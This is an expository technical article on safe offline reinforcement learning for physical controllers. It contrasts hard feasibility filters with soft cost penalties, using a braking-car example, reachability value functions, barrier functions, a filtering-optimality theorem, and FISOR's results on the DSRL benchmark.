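# Hard feasibility filters and soft penalties in safe offline control

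## Control from logged data, safety limits and feasible sets

Offline control uses a controller trained on a fixed dataset, with no further trials during learning. Safe offline control adds limits that the controller must respect once it runs. The field grew out of reinforcement learning, a family of methods that use numerical rewards to improve a decision rule, and most of its papers carry the label "offline safe reinforcement learning". The approach is most appealing where experiments are unacceptable. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) gives the example of the Singapore strait, where ships adjust speed and heading in narrow lanes between anchorages and land. Letting a program learn by trial and error there would risk real collisions, but existing traffic provides an extensive record of positions, speeds and headings.

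Logs of past traffic contain no tests of a new controller, so designers need a way to enforce safety limits without such tests. Some use a hard filter, which rejects unacceptable actions before they reach the machine. Others use a soft penalty, which lowers the score of actions that look dangerous but still allows the controller to choose them.

### The decision problem

At each time step, the system is in a state $s$ (for a car, its distance from an obstacle and its speed). The controller picks an action $a$, such as how hard to brake, and the dynamics $P(s' \mid s,a)$ give the probability of each next state $s'$. A reward $r(s,a)$ measures progress on the task, and a nonnegative cost $c(s)$ measures harm. The policy $\pi$ maps each state to an action or to probabilities of actions. A value function gives the expected total reward from each state onward under a policy, usually with a discount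 factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A cost value function gives the expected total cost in the same way.

Costs usually derive from a violation function $h(s)$, which is positive when the state breaks a limit and zero or negative otherwise. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, set the cost equal to $h$ wherever $h$ is positive and to zero elsewhere, so a worse violation gets a higher cost. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, point out that such a graded measurement is often missing in practice. Many methods use only two values instead. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, use −1 for a state without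 cost and 25 for a state with one. A state that barely avoids a violation then gets the same label as one far from any violation, so any information about how close the danger was has to come from the order of the recorded states.

The standard way to put these pieces together is the constrained Markov decision process. In its offline form it reads:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} c(s_t)\Big] \le \ell, \qquad D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta) \le \epsilon$$

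The policy should earn as much reward as possible while its expected total cost per run stays at or below the cost limit $\ell$. The offline setting also requires the policy to stay within a distance $\epsilon$ of the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$, meaning whatever chose the actions in the dataset. Zheng and colleagues stress that these three demands can conflict. Methods that learn the reward values, the cost values and the policy together are also prone to instability, because a small error in one feeds into the others.

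### What a fixed dataset takes away

A learner that can experiment will sooner or later try an action that it overrates, and the result will correct the estimate. A learner limited to logged data gets no such correction. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains how the error spreads in Q-learning, which estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state. The training target for $Q(s,a)$ is the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. The maximum runs over all actions, including those never taken at $s'$ in the logged data. If $Q$ overrates one of them, the maximum tends to select it, and the error passes back to $s$ and then to the states before $s$.

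Estimates of danger tend to err in the opposite direction from estimates of reward. The calculation takes the minimum predicted violation over all actions, so it tends to select actions missing from the data whose danger is underestimated. Zheng and colleagues and Keswani and colleagues both warn of this. Away from the data, a controller can therefore overestimate the reward and underestimate the risk of the same action.

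The underlying problem is distribution shift. The learned policy reaches states and takes actions in different proportions from the dataset, and some of these states and actions are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the dataset. One remedy is to keep the policy near the behaviour policy. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes another, which is to change the value estimates to discourage unsupported actions.

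Logged data also contains few failures, and skilled operators produce even fewer. When a robot comes close to an obstacle during data collection, someone stops it. The recording ends on a state that breaks no limit, although the robot's inertia would have carried it into the obstacle a moment later. Xue and colleagues observe that existing methods often treat such a final state as no more dangerous than any other. Their study assumes a main dataset with no violations, supplemented by at most 100 unsafe transitions.

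### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint must hold at every step of every run. A soft constraint is one that the controller may break for a penalty, or that must hold only on average. The cost limit in the formula above is soft whenever $\ell$ is greater than zero. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways to write a safety constraint. The limit on expected total cost is among the most popular, partly because it has the same mathematical form as the reward. Much stricter versions require the cost to stay under a threshold at every step with probability 1.

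A soft limit applies to the average over runs, so even the best solution to the soft problem can break the limit on individual runs, as *Safe Score Matching* (2026) points out. For example, if the limit is an average of one unsafe step per run, ninety-nine clean runs and one run with a hundred unsafe steps meet it exactly. A soft limit still gives some protection, because the probability that a run contains any violation is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, an inequality recorded by Wachi and colleagues. A limit of 0.01 therefore keeps at least 99% of runs clean, whereas a limit of 10 guarantees nothing about the share of clean runs. The small limits needed for a strong guarantee are also difficult to meet from logged data, as *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes.

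Setting the limit on expected cost to zero turns the soft constraint into a hard one, because costs are never negative and an expected cost of zero leaves no room for violations. Wang and Zhang (2026) state their problem this way in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. However, a learned cost value carries some error and hardly ever equals exactly zero, so a literal test would reject nearly every policy. Zheng and colleagues avoid this with a safety value function, which records the worst future violation rather than the sum of costs and can fall well below zero when a state is comfortably safe.

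The choice between hard and soft constraints depends on the consequences of a violation. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation is catastrophic, as in avoiding car collisions or controlling aircraft attitude or power grid voltage. Hard constraints require accurate models and some tolerance for conservatism, which means refusing some safe actions or giving up reward for safety. Soft constraints suit preferences and recoverable violations, such as slightly exceeding a speed limit.

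### The braking car

A controller that has to keep a limit at every future step cannot judge a state by its present condition alone. For example, a car driving towards a wall at 10 m/s with a maximum braking rate of 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop (the square of its speed divided by twice the braking rate, or 100 / 10). If the car is 9 m from the wall, its present state is safe because it has not hit anything, but even with full braking it will reach the wall about 1.4 seconds later, still moving at roughly 3 m/s.

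The state is safe but not feasible. A state is feasible if some policy can keep every limit from then on, and the feasible set contains all such states. For this car, at speed $v$ and distance $d$, the feasible set is $d \ge v^2/10$, so at 20 m/s the car needs 40 m. Robot planners have long worked with the complement of this set. *Inevitable collision states* defines these as states from which a collision eventually occurs whatever the robot does, and *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of a planning textbook, notes that this region grows with the square of the speed.

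Checking a short way ahead does not solve the problem. The car at 9 m would pass a check on the next tenth of a second, and would keep passing it for more than a second. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with a planner that looks five steps ahead in a braking task and places no condition on the plan's final state. The planner optimizes its objective at first, and by the time it brakes as hard as it can, no action can prevent the violation.

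Average cost is also a poor warning in practice. An exact cost value function would register the coming crash at 9 m, but such a function is hard to learn from data with very few crashes, because the cost signal is sparse. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) compared its own method with four that limit expected cost, on a braking task of this kind from 15 starting states. Three of the four failed the stopping condition from at least one start. The fourth always stopped in time, but its driving cost was on average 39% above the optimum. The paper's own method, which learns a signal of future infeasibility, stopped in time from every start at about 1% above the optimum. All five methods learned by trial, on a task with only two state variables, so the result illustrates the distinction but settles little about offline control.

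A state is feasible if at least one policy can stay safe from it, even if others fail. For example, a policy that never brakes harder than 2.5 m/s² needs 20 m to stop from 10 m/s. It will crash if it starts braking 15 m from an obstacle, but the state is still feasible because a policy that brakes harder could stop in time.

### Three meanings of "feasible"

Much of the confusion in this literature comes from the word "feasibility". Yang and colleagues complain that papers on safe reinforcement learning use inconsistent terms, and that feasibility in this field differs from the classical notion in control theory, which is that an optimisation problem has a solution. For offline control, the important distinction is among lasting safety, physical possibility and support in the data.

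The car lacks lasting safety at 9 m. Wang and Zhang call the set of states with lasting safety the viability kernel.

Physically impossible plans became a problem when controllers began to generate whole plans at once. Many now use diffusion models, which produce a sequence of states by removing noise from a random start, but this procedure does not ensure that the sequence obeys the dynamics. In a maze example in *Shortcut Trajectory Planning for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a generated path runs straight through obstacle cells. The path's predicted reward may be high, but no robot can follow it, so the method corrects the path's score. Similarly, a plan that stops the car within 5 m from a speed of 10 m/s satisfies every safety limit, but the car cannot physically carry it out.

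An action or state has support in the data if the dataset covers it. Some offline methods allow only actions that the behaviour policy might have taken, a rule that *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) classes as a support constraint. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) turns support into a safety condition. It uses a world model, a learned model that predicts future states, and counts a predicted state as a failure if the model's uncertainty there exceeds a threshold.

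An action can be physically possible, safe or supported by the data without being all three. Full braking at 12 m is possible and keeps the car safe, but the data do not support it if every driver in the log braked gently. A recorded crash is physically possible and has support in the data, but it is unsafe.

One score or term often covers more than one property. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2026) scores the first steps of a plan by how far they depart from the predictions of a model trained on the dataset. A large departure may mean that the step is impossible, or only that the dataset contains nothing like it. *Model-Based Diffusion Sampling for Predictive Control in Offline Decision Making* (Balim, Li and Du, 2025) uses "feasible" both for plans that agree with the dynamics and for plans whose predicted cost fits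 the remaining budget. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls a policy feasible if its expected total cost stays under a threshold, which permits an occasional crash. It is clearer to use "feasible" only for lasting safety and to give the other properties their own names.

Suppose the log contains only gentle braking at 2.5 m/s². For a car travelling at 10 m/s, it then includes safe stops only from 20 m or more. The car is also feasible between 10 m and 20 m, where it can stop by braking harder, but no recorded run demonstrates this. Wang and Zhang therefore distinguish the viability kernel from the part of it that the behaviour policy's actions support. Their method can recover only this smaller part if the behaviour policy did not cover the rest.

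### Refusing the action or charging for it

Now suppose the car is 10.5 m from the wall, moving at 10 m/s, and its controller selects an action every 0.1 s. If the controller selects coasting, the car will be 9.5 m from the wall at the next step, which is safe but no longer feasible. A safety filter replaces coasting with the action from a backup policy, here full braking, and the car stops 0.5 m from the wall.

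A soft penalty lowers an unsafe action's score instead of ruling the action out. Suppose coasting earns 2 points more than braking but leaves the car 9.5 m from the wall, where even the best braking would overshoot by half a metre. If the designer sets the penalty at 10 points per metre of predicted overshoot, coasting loses 5 points and the controller brakes. At 3 points per metre, coasting loses only 1.5 points, so the controller coasts and the car hits the wall. The choice therefore depends on the penalty weight, which Lagrangian methods adjust during training until the average overshoot meets its limit.

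The filter's clear advantage in this example appears only under the assumption that the designer knows how hard the car can brake. Three disputed points determine how much of that advantage remains. The first is how many safe actions a filter blocks. If a cautious designer assumes braking of only 4 m/s², the filter will require 12.5 m and forbid coasting at 12 m, even though the real car could coast there and still stop in time. The second is what happens when the dynamics model is wrong in the dangerous direction. If the filter is built for 5 m/s² and a wet road allows only 4, it will let the car coast at 12 m, when it is already too late to stop. A penalty computed from the same model would be zero there and give no warning either. The third is whether feasibility checks work in high-dimensional tasks. Two numbers describe the car, so its feasible set can be drawn on paper. A walking robot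 needs many more, and the classical method of computing the set on a grid of states becomes computationally demanding as their number grows.

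## The case for rejecting unsafe actions

Engineers who favour hard filters worry about failures that good performance cannot offset. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) gives the examples of an autonomous car driving off the highway and a drone falling out of the sky. It treats safety in such systems as a requirement to meet before comparing speed or efficiency.

A limit on average cost does not express this requirement, because it ignores how the cost is spread over runs. Under a limit of 5, a policy that incurs a cost of 50 in one run out of ten and none in the other nine is as acceptable as one that incurs 5 in every run. If 5 stands for a few seconds slightly over the speed limit and 50 for a crash, most people would much prefer the second policy. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires that the system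 stay out of every failure state forever with probability 1.

An average also applies only to the conditions it was measured under. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a robot in a competitive game can keep within its cost limit against the opponents it trained with but exceed it against a new one. Testing is a slow way to find such cases. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that automated cars would need hundreds of millions of miles of test driving to demonstrate a commonly required level of safety. The paper argues for a provable check at run time instead of relying on testing alone.

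A designer can also build one filter for a machine and its limits, then reuse it for every task as long as the dynamics and limits stay the same.

Hsu and colleagues argue that a safety guarantee always comes with conditions, such as the type of road, the weather and the behaviour of other drivers, which engineers call the operational design domain. For the braking car, the guarantee would be that it will not hit the wall provided that its brakes deliver 5 m/s². This answers the common objection that such guarantees aim at absolute safety, which no real machine can have. But someone has to know the conditions, and a designer who has only logged data may not.

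### Computing the feasible set

A filter needs to know which states are feasible. The classical way to find out is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which computes the safety value function $V(s)$, the worst violation that will occur even if the controller acts as safely as possible. In discrete time, with $f(s,a)$ as the next state, the function satisfies

$$V(s) = \max\Big\{\, h(s),\; \min_{a} V\big(f(s,a)\big) \Big\}.$$

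The worst violation from now on is the larger of the present one, $h(s)$, and the worst one still to come. The minimum is there because the controller can choose the action that leads to the least dangerous next state.

For the car, let $h$ be the number of metres by which it has passed the wall's position, so that $h = -9$ when the wall is 9 m ahead. A computer can solve the recursion by starting with $V = h$ and applying the formula repeatedly. Each pass extends the prediction by 0.1 s. At 9 m and 10 m/s, the first estimate is −9, which appears very safe. The estimate is still slightly negative after 13 passes but becomes positive on the 14th, because even a fully braking car reaches the wall within 1.4 s. It settles at 1 after 20 passes, because the best possible braking overshoots by 1 m. For any speed $v$ and distance $d$, $V = v^2/10 - d$, so the condition $V \le 0$ is the stopping-distance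 rule for this car.

The states with $V(s) \le 0$ form the largest feasible set, since every state outside it leads to a violation whatever the controller does. The calculation also yields a backup policy, which takes the action that attains the minimum. If the designer is unsure of the dynamics, the formula can include the worst disturbance within assumed bounds, so the resulting set is safe against every disturbance within those bounds.

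*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) carries out the continuous-time version of this calculation for a simulated car on a race track. Five numbers describe the car: two for position and one each for heading, speed and turning rate. The grid over these numbers had about 159 million points. As speed rises, the set of feasible positions shrinks away from the track's edges. Grids become impractical beyond about six such numbers, so for larger systems researchers train a neural network to approximate $V$.

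Training a network raises a difficulty that the grid calculation avoids by starting from $h$. The recursion has more than one solution. If $h$ never exceeds 5, for instance, the function that equals 5 everywhere also satisfies it, and a network that starts from arbitrary values may settle on a wrong solution. The usual remedy is a discounted recursion, which has only one:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\Big\{\, h(s),\; \min_{a} V\big(f(s,a)\big) \Big\}.$$

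Its solution approaches the true safety value as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A lower $\gamma$ gives the present state more weight, so the solution may not reflect a distant crash. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and steps of 0.1 s, the value for the car at 9 m drops below −1.8, and the state appears feasible even though a crash is certain. With $\gamma = 0.9995$, which Wang and colleagues used for one of their learned functions, the value stays close to 1.

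### Four kinds of filter

The simplest design is the value-based filter. It looks up the safety value of the state that the proposed action would lead to, passes the action if the value is zero or less, and otherwise applies the backup policy. In the earlier example of the car 10.5 m from the wall, coasting leads to a state with a value of 0.5, so the filter brakes instead. Designers often train a network to learn a value $Q(s,a)$ for each state-action pair, so the filter doesn't need a dynamics model at run time. The check is quick, but it relies on the learned values being accurate. If the network wrongly gives a fatal action a negative value, the filter passes it.

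A rollout-based filter instead tests each proposed action in a simulator, applying it for one step and then following the backup policy for a fixed number of steps. The action passes only if the simulated run breaks no limit and ends in a condition known to be safe indefinitely, such as standing still. If the filter refuses the next proposal, the controller can carry out the safe stop it has already simulated. A poor backup policy therefore makes the filter refuse more actions, but does not make it pass dangerous ones. For example, if the backup policy brakes at only 2.5 m/s², the filter will forbid coasting at 15 m, even though harder braking would still stop the car in time. *Policy Library CBF*, a 2026 paper on rollout filters, reduces such refusals by simulating several backup policies in parallel. The filter is reliable only if the simulator matches the real machine.

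Control barrier functions intervene earlier and more gradually. A barrier function $B(s)$ is zero or negative on a set of states that the system can remain in, and the filter limits how fast $B$ may rise towards zero. In a common version, the limit on the rate is proportional to the remaining margin, with a constant $\kappa$. Many machines have dynamics in which the state changes at a rate $f_0(s) + G(s)a$, which is linear in the action apart from a fixed term. For these, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every control step:

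$$\min_{a}\; \| a - a_{\text{proposed}} \|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla B(s)\cdot\big(f_0(s) + G(s)\,a\big) \le -\kappa\, B(s).$$

The solution is the action closest to the proposed one among those that keep the rate within the limit. Minimising a squared distance under a linear constraint is a quadratic program, which computers solve fast enough for real-time control.

The car's safety value $v^2/10 - d$ can serve as its barrier function. When the car brakes at $a$ m/s², this value rises at $v(1 - a/5)$ metres per second. The filter limits that rate to $\kappa$ times the margin $d - v^2/10$. Suppose $\kappa$ is 2 per second, the speed is 10 m/s and the controller proposes coasting. At 15 m the margin is 5 m and the permitted rate is 10, so the filter allows coasting. At 12 m the permitted rate is 4, and the filter imposes braking of 3 m/s². At 10.5 m it imposes 4.5 m/s². A value-based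 filter would still have allowed coasting at 12 m, so the barrier filter gives a smoother ride but overrides some safe actions.

There is no general method for finding a barrier function, and a poor one makes the filter less safe. Wang and colleagues tested several in their race-car simulation, running 100 races with each and using the same kind of filter throughout. All 100 races ended without a collision when they used the safety value from the grid, but only 68 did with a standard hand-derived barrier that ignores how hard the car can brake and turn.

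Shields, the remaining type, come from computer science and suit models with a finite number of states and actions. A program deletes every action that might lead to a failure state, treats any state with no actions left as a failure too, and repeats until nothing changes. The controller can then choose any remaining action. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) extends the idea to limits on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. Its guarantee covers both training and later use, but only if the part of the model that determines when the system becomes unsafe, called the safety dynamics, is known.

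In practice, every filter also depends on the rest of the control system. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists as requirements up-to-date state estimates with justified error bounds, corrective actions that the machine can perform, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails.

### Chattering

A filter that intervenes only at the last moment can make a car's ride jerky. If the task controller is set to maintain speed, the filter brakes at the edge of the feasible set, the car regains a little margin, the controller speeds up again, and the filter brakes again. Researchers call these repeated overrides chattering. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) attributes them to task policies that ignore safety and keep trying to leave the feasible set.

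Barrier functions reduce the problem because they start intervening earlier. Princeton University describes a driving study in which a barrier-type filter gave a smoother ride than a filter that switched at the last moment, and drivers said they were more satisfied with it.

Another remedy is to train the task policy together with the filter, but the filter can hide what the policy needs to learn. If the filter raises every proposal below 3 m/s² of braking to exactly 3, then proposals of 0, 1 and 2 all produce the same motion and the same reward, and the policy gets no signal that 2 was the closest to 3. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. The common fix is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to how far the filter changed the action, so even people who favor hard filters often train with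 a soft penalty.

### A proof that filtering need not cost performance

Many researchers assume that a filter must reduce the reward a controller can earn. Oh and colleagues proved that a sufficiently good filter does not. Their result concerns a perfect filter, an idea that Hsu and colleagues had already described. For a feasible state $s$, let $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ be the set of actions after which every possible next state is feasible. A filter $\phi$ takes a state and a proposed action and returns the action to execute. It is perfect if, in every feasible state,

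1. $\phi(s,a)$ belongs to $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ for every proposed action $a$, and
2. $\phi(s,a) = a$ whenever $a$ already belongs to $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$.

A perfect filter thus blocks every unsafe action and refuses no safe ones. The learner trains in a filtered environment, where each proposal passes through $\phi$ before it takes effect and the reward depends on the action executed. The learner does not need to know that the filter exists. The theorem assumes that every run starts in a feasible state, that rewards are bounded and that the dynamics do not change over time. Under these assumptions:

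- every run stays in the feasible set, during training as well as afterwards, whatever policy makes the proposals;
- a learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges in the filtered environment;
- a policy that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value in the filtered environment also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy in the original one, provided that it runs through the same filter.

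The proof of the last claim rests on one observation. When the proposals range over all actions, the filter's outputs range over exactly the safe actions. Condition 1 ensures that no unsafe action comes out, and condition 2 ensures that every safe action can, because proposing it is enough. For any estimate $V_r$ of future reward, it follows that

$$\max_{a}\Big\{ r\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V_r(s') \mid s,\phi(s,a)\big] \Big\} \;=\; \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V_r(s') \mid s,a\big] \Big\}.$$

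The left side is the equation for the best value in the filtered environment, and the right side is the one for the best value among safe policies. Each equation has a single solution because of the discount factor, so the two best values are equal. A policy also earns the same reward in the original and filtered environments because the executed actions are identical.

Wu and colleagues extended the result to two-player games. If both players use perfect filters, equilibrium strategies in the filtered game are also in equilibrium among all safe strategies. They left open what can be guaranteed when the filters are imperfect.

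The second condition matters most, and many practical filters fail it. The barrier filter in the car example overrides coasting at 12 m even though coasting there is safe, so the theorem does not cover that filter. Filters that switch at the last moment can satisfy the condition, but these are the filters that chatter. The theorem does not rule out chattering. If the reward does not penalize jerky motion, a policy that constantly proposes unsafe actions can still be optimal, because the reward depends only on the executed actions.

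The first condition also requires every possible outcome of a safe action to be feasible, however unlikely. If the model includes disturbances of unlimited size, such as Gaussian noise, there may be no safe actions, so the designer has to assume some bound on the disturbances.

### The Safety Gymnasium tests

Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, using a small car with two driven wheels. In the Goal task, the car drives to a target while avoiding four pillars and the surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast around a circle without crossing the wall. Each observation contains 72 numbers in Goal and 40 in Circle, mostly from motion sensors and simulated laser range-finders, which is far too many to cover with a grid.

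They therefore trained neural networks to approximate the safety value function and the backup policy, and built two filters from them. The value-based filter relied on the learned values, while the rollout-based filter simulated up to 100 steps ahead and passed a proposed action only if the car could come to a safe stop. For comparison, they trained one policy with Constrained Policy Optimization, which limits expected cost, and another with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, ending each run at the first violation. The filtered policies also used soft actor-critic.

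Over five training runs with different random seeds, the rollout-based filter allowed no violations in either task. The value-based filter allowed some because of errors in the network, though fewer than either comparison method. In the Goal task, the two filtered policies earned nearly the same reward. Constrained Policy Optimization earned much less within the training budget and caught up only with longer training. In the Circle task, the policy with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and earned the most, while the one with the value-based filter did about as well as plain soft actor-critic.

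These results show that a good filter can be compatible with high reward, but they are weaker evidence for the theorem. Nobody knows the best safe reward in these tasks, so a filter could have reduced reward even where its policy matched the other methods. In Circle, the policy with the value-based filter earned clearly less than the one with the rollout-based filter, so it had not reached the best safe performance.

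The setup also gave the filters advantages that offline control lacks. The filters' networks trained for 2 million simulated steps, compared with 100,000 for the Goal policies and 150,000 for the Circle policies, and the violation counts cover only the training of the task policies. The rollout-based filter could simulate the task's dynamics at every decision. For the value-based filter, the researchers tried several safety margins and kept the one with the highest reward and fewest violations. A designer with only logged data cannot run those trials and has to set the margin another way, such as by calibrating it on held-out data.

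### What survives with only logged data

The theorem guarantees safety for any task policy, including one learned offline. If the designer knows enough physics to build a correct filter, the filter will protect the machine however bad the policy is. For the car, a lower bound on braking strength and reliable measurements of speed and distance are enough.

The performance guarantee is harder to keep because it assumes that the policy trained with the filter in place, and a log usually comes from operation without one. Wu and colleagues measured how much this can matter in a simulated game where four-legged robots race to reach each other's end of a field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Policies trained with the filter won 76.5% of their games. Adding the filter to four other methods only after training raised their share of runs without a violation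 by up to 22.4 percentage points, but none won more than 53.5% of its games. In a version with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter after training lowered the win rate of three of the four, and the best of them fell from 68.1% to 46.0%. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter constantly intervened.

An offline learner can avoid part of this loss by taking the maximum over only the safe actions when it estimates future reward, as the equation in the proof suggests. This requires no new trials if the filter is already known. However, Oh and colleagues' convergence result still requires the learner to see enough of the relevant states and actions, and a log covers only what the behaviour policy did. A more permissive filter therefore gives an offline controller more freedom to act on its least reliable estimates. With the log of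 gentle braking described earlier, even a perfect filter would allow the car to coast at 15 m, where the log contains no safe stops and the reward estimates are guesses. The car would be safe there, but it might perform badly.

A larger difficulty arises when the physics is unknown and the filter must be learned from the log. The recursion for $V$ requires the next state for every action, but the log records only one action at a time. Hess and colleagues note that dangerous edge cases are rare and expensive to collect, which weakens a learned filter as much as a learned controller. Even with unlimited training in simulation, Wu and colleagues' learned filter left violations in 10% of games. Rao and colleagues add that recent offline methods either need slow repeated computation at run time or compress the result into a faster policy with weaker guarantees. The methods they mean include FISOR,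 in which Zheng and colleagues estimate the largest feasible set directly from logged data.

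## Learning the feasible set from logged data

FISOR (Feasibility-guided Safe Offline RL) estimates the safety value without knowing the outcomes of unlogged actions. Zheng and colleagues published it in 2024. The earlier offline methods they knew of all limited expected cost, while FISOR aimed for zero violations. It learns the feasible set, the reward values and the policy in separate stages. The safety and reward values don't depend on a policy that is still changing, which removes a common source of instability.

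### Finding the safest logged action

FISOR learns the safety value $V_h(s)$ and a matching $Q_h(s,a)$, the worst violation that will follow if the controller takes action $a$ first and then acts as safely as possible. For each logged step from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$, training moves $Q_h(s,a)$ towards the target

$$(1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\big\{h(s),\, V_h(s')\big\}.$$

Zheng and colleagues call this update the feasible Bellman operator. It is the discounted recursion of reachability theory, applied one logged step at a time. The log supplies everything in it except $V_h(s')$, which should be the minimum of $Q_h(s',a')$ over all actions $a'$. To avoid underestimating the danger of unlogged actions, FISOR fits $V_h$ to logged actions only, using a lopsided squared error:

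$$L(u) = \big|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u > 0)\big|\,u^2, \qquad u = Q_h(s,a) - V_h(s).$$

FISOR sets $\tau = 0.9$ on every task, so a squared error counts nine times as much when $V_h$ is above the value of a logged action as when it is below. This pulls $V_h$ towards the values of the safest logged actions, whereas an ordinary squared error would bring it to the average of $Q_h over the logged actions. This kind of asymmetric average is called an expectile. It is "reversed" here because the technique comes from implicit Q-learning, which favours the highest rewards. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V_h$ approaches the minimum of $Q_h$ over the logged actions.

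With $\tau = 0.9$, the expectile can still be far from that minimum. Suppose the cars in a log turn left and right equally often at a junction, and that turning left causes a violation at the next step while turning right never does. With the labels that Keswani and colleagues take from FISOR, turning right has a value of about −1 and turning left about 25. The expectile $V_h$ is then 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 25 = 1.6, which is positive, so the junction counts as infeasible even though half the drivers passed it safely. About 74% of them would have to turn right for $V_h$ to fall to zero. With $\tau = 0.99$, the even split would give about −0.7 and the junction would count as feasible.

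### From the feasible set to a policy

FISOR then imitates the logged actions, giving each a weight $w(s,a)$. In the ideal solution, the policy is proportional to $\pi_\beta(a \mid s)\,w(s,a)$, with

$$w(s,a) = \begin{cases} \exp\big(\alpha_1 A_r(s,a)\big) & \text{if } V_h(s) \le 0 \text{ and } Q_h(s,a) \le 0,\\ 0 & \text{if } V_h(s) \le 0 \text{ and } Q_h(s,a) > 0,\\ \exp\big(-\alpha_2 A_h(s,a)\big) & \text{if } V_h(s) > 0. \end{cases}$$

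Here $A_r = Q_r - V_r$ compares the action's expected reward with that of good logged actions in the same state, and $A_h = Q_h - V_h$ measures how much more dangerous the action is than the safest logged actions there. The constants $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ determine how far the policy may move from the behaviour policy.

FISOR uses a hard cut-off inside the feasible set and a soft ranking outside it. In a feasible state, unsafe actions get no weight, and safe actions get more weight the higher their expected reward. In an infeasible state, reward does not affect the weight, which falls as the danger rises. For the car at 9 m, a crash is certain, but hard braking reduces the overshoot, so it gets the most weight if the log contains any.

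The policy is a diffusion model. At run time, it draws 16 candidate actions and executes the one with the lowest $Q_h$. This is weaker than a safety filter because it has no threshold or backup policy, so if all 16 candidates are unsafe, the policy still executes the least unsafe one. This selection rule can also reduce reward in feasible states, where the safest candidate may not be the most rewarding safe one.

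Another weakness of FISOR is that it learns reward values from all logged actions, safe or unsafe. A high-reward shortcut through a hazard therefore raises the value of the states that lead to it, even though the policy should never take the shortcut. The equation in Oh and colleagues' proof avoids this by taking the maximum over safe actions only.

*FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) uses the same split between feasible and infeasible states inside a world model that works from camera images. It then fine-tunes the policy with new trials, which goes beyond offline control.

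### Results on the DSRL benchmark

Most of the evidence comes from DSRL, a benchmark introduced in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). For each task, it provides logged observations, actions, rewards and costs, and a simulator for testing the finished policy. Its 38 tasks come from three suites, according to *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In Safety-Gymnasium, simulated robots reach goals, press buttons, push objects or run under a speed limit. Bullet-Safety-Gym has shorter tasks for a ball, a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant". MetaDrive simulates driving in traffic.

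Normalised reward is 0 for the lowest-scoring run in the dataset and 1 for the highest. Normalised cost is the average total cost per run divided by the cost limit, so a method passes a task if its normalised cost is 1 or less.

Zheng and colleagues tested FISOR on 26 tasks, with three random seeds and 20 test runs per seed. They set the cost limit at 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the other two suites. FISOR was the only one of seven methods to pass every task. The table lists average reward, then average cost, for FISOR and three of the other methods.

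| Method | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.35 / 6.05 | 0.72 / 10.58 | 0.40 / 3.21 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 0.50 / 4.31 | 0.63 / 2.09 | 0.25 / 1.45 |
| Constraints Penalized Q-learning | 0.02 / 10.58 | 0.32 / 5.28 | −0.06 / 0.24 |
| FISOR | 0.30 / 0.35 | 0.39 / 0.10 | 0.36 / 0.25 |

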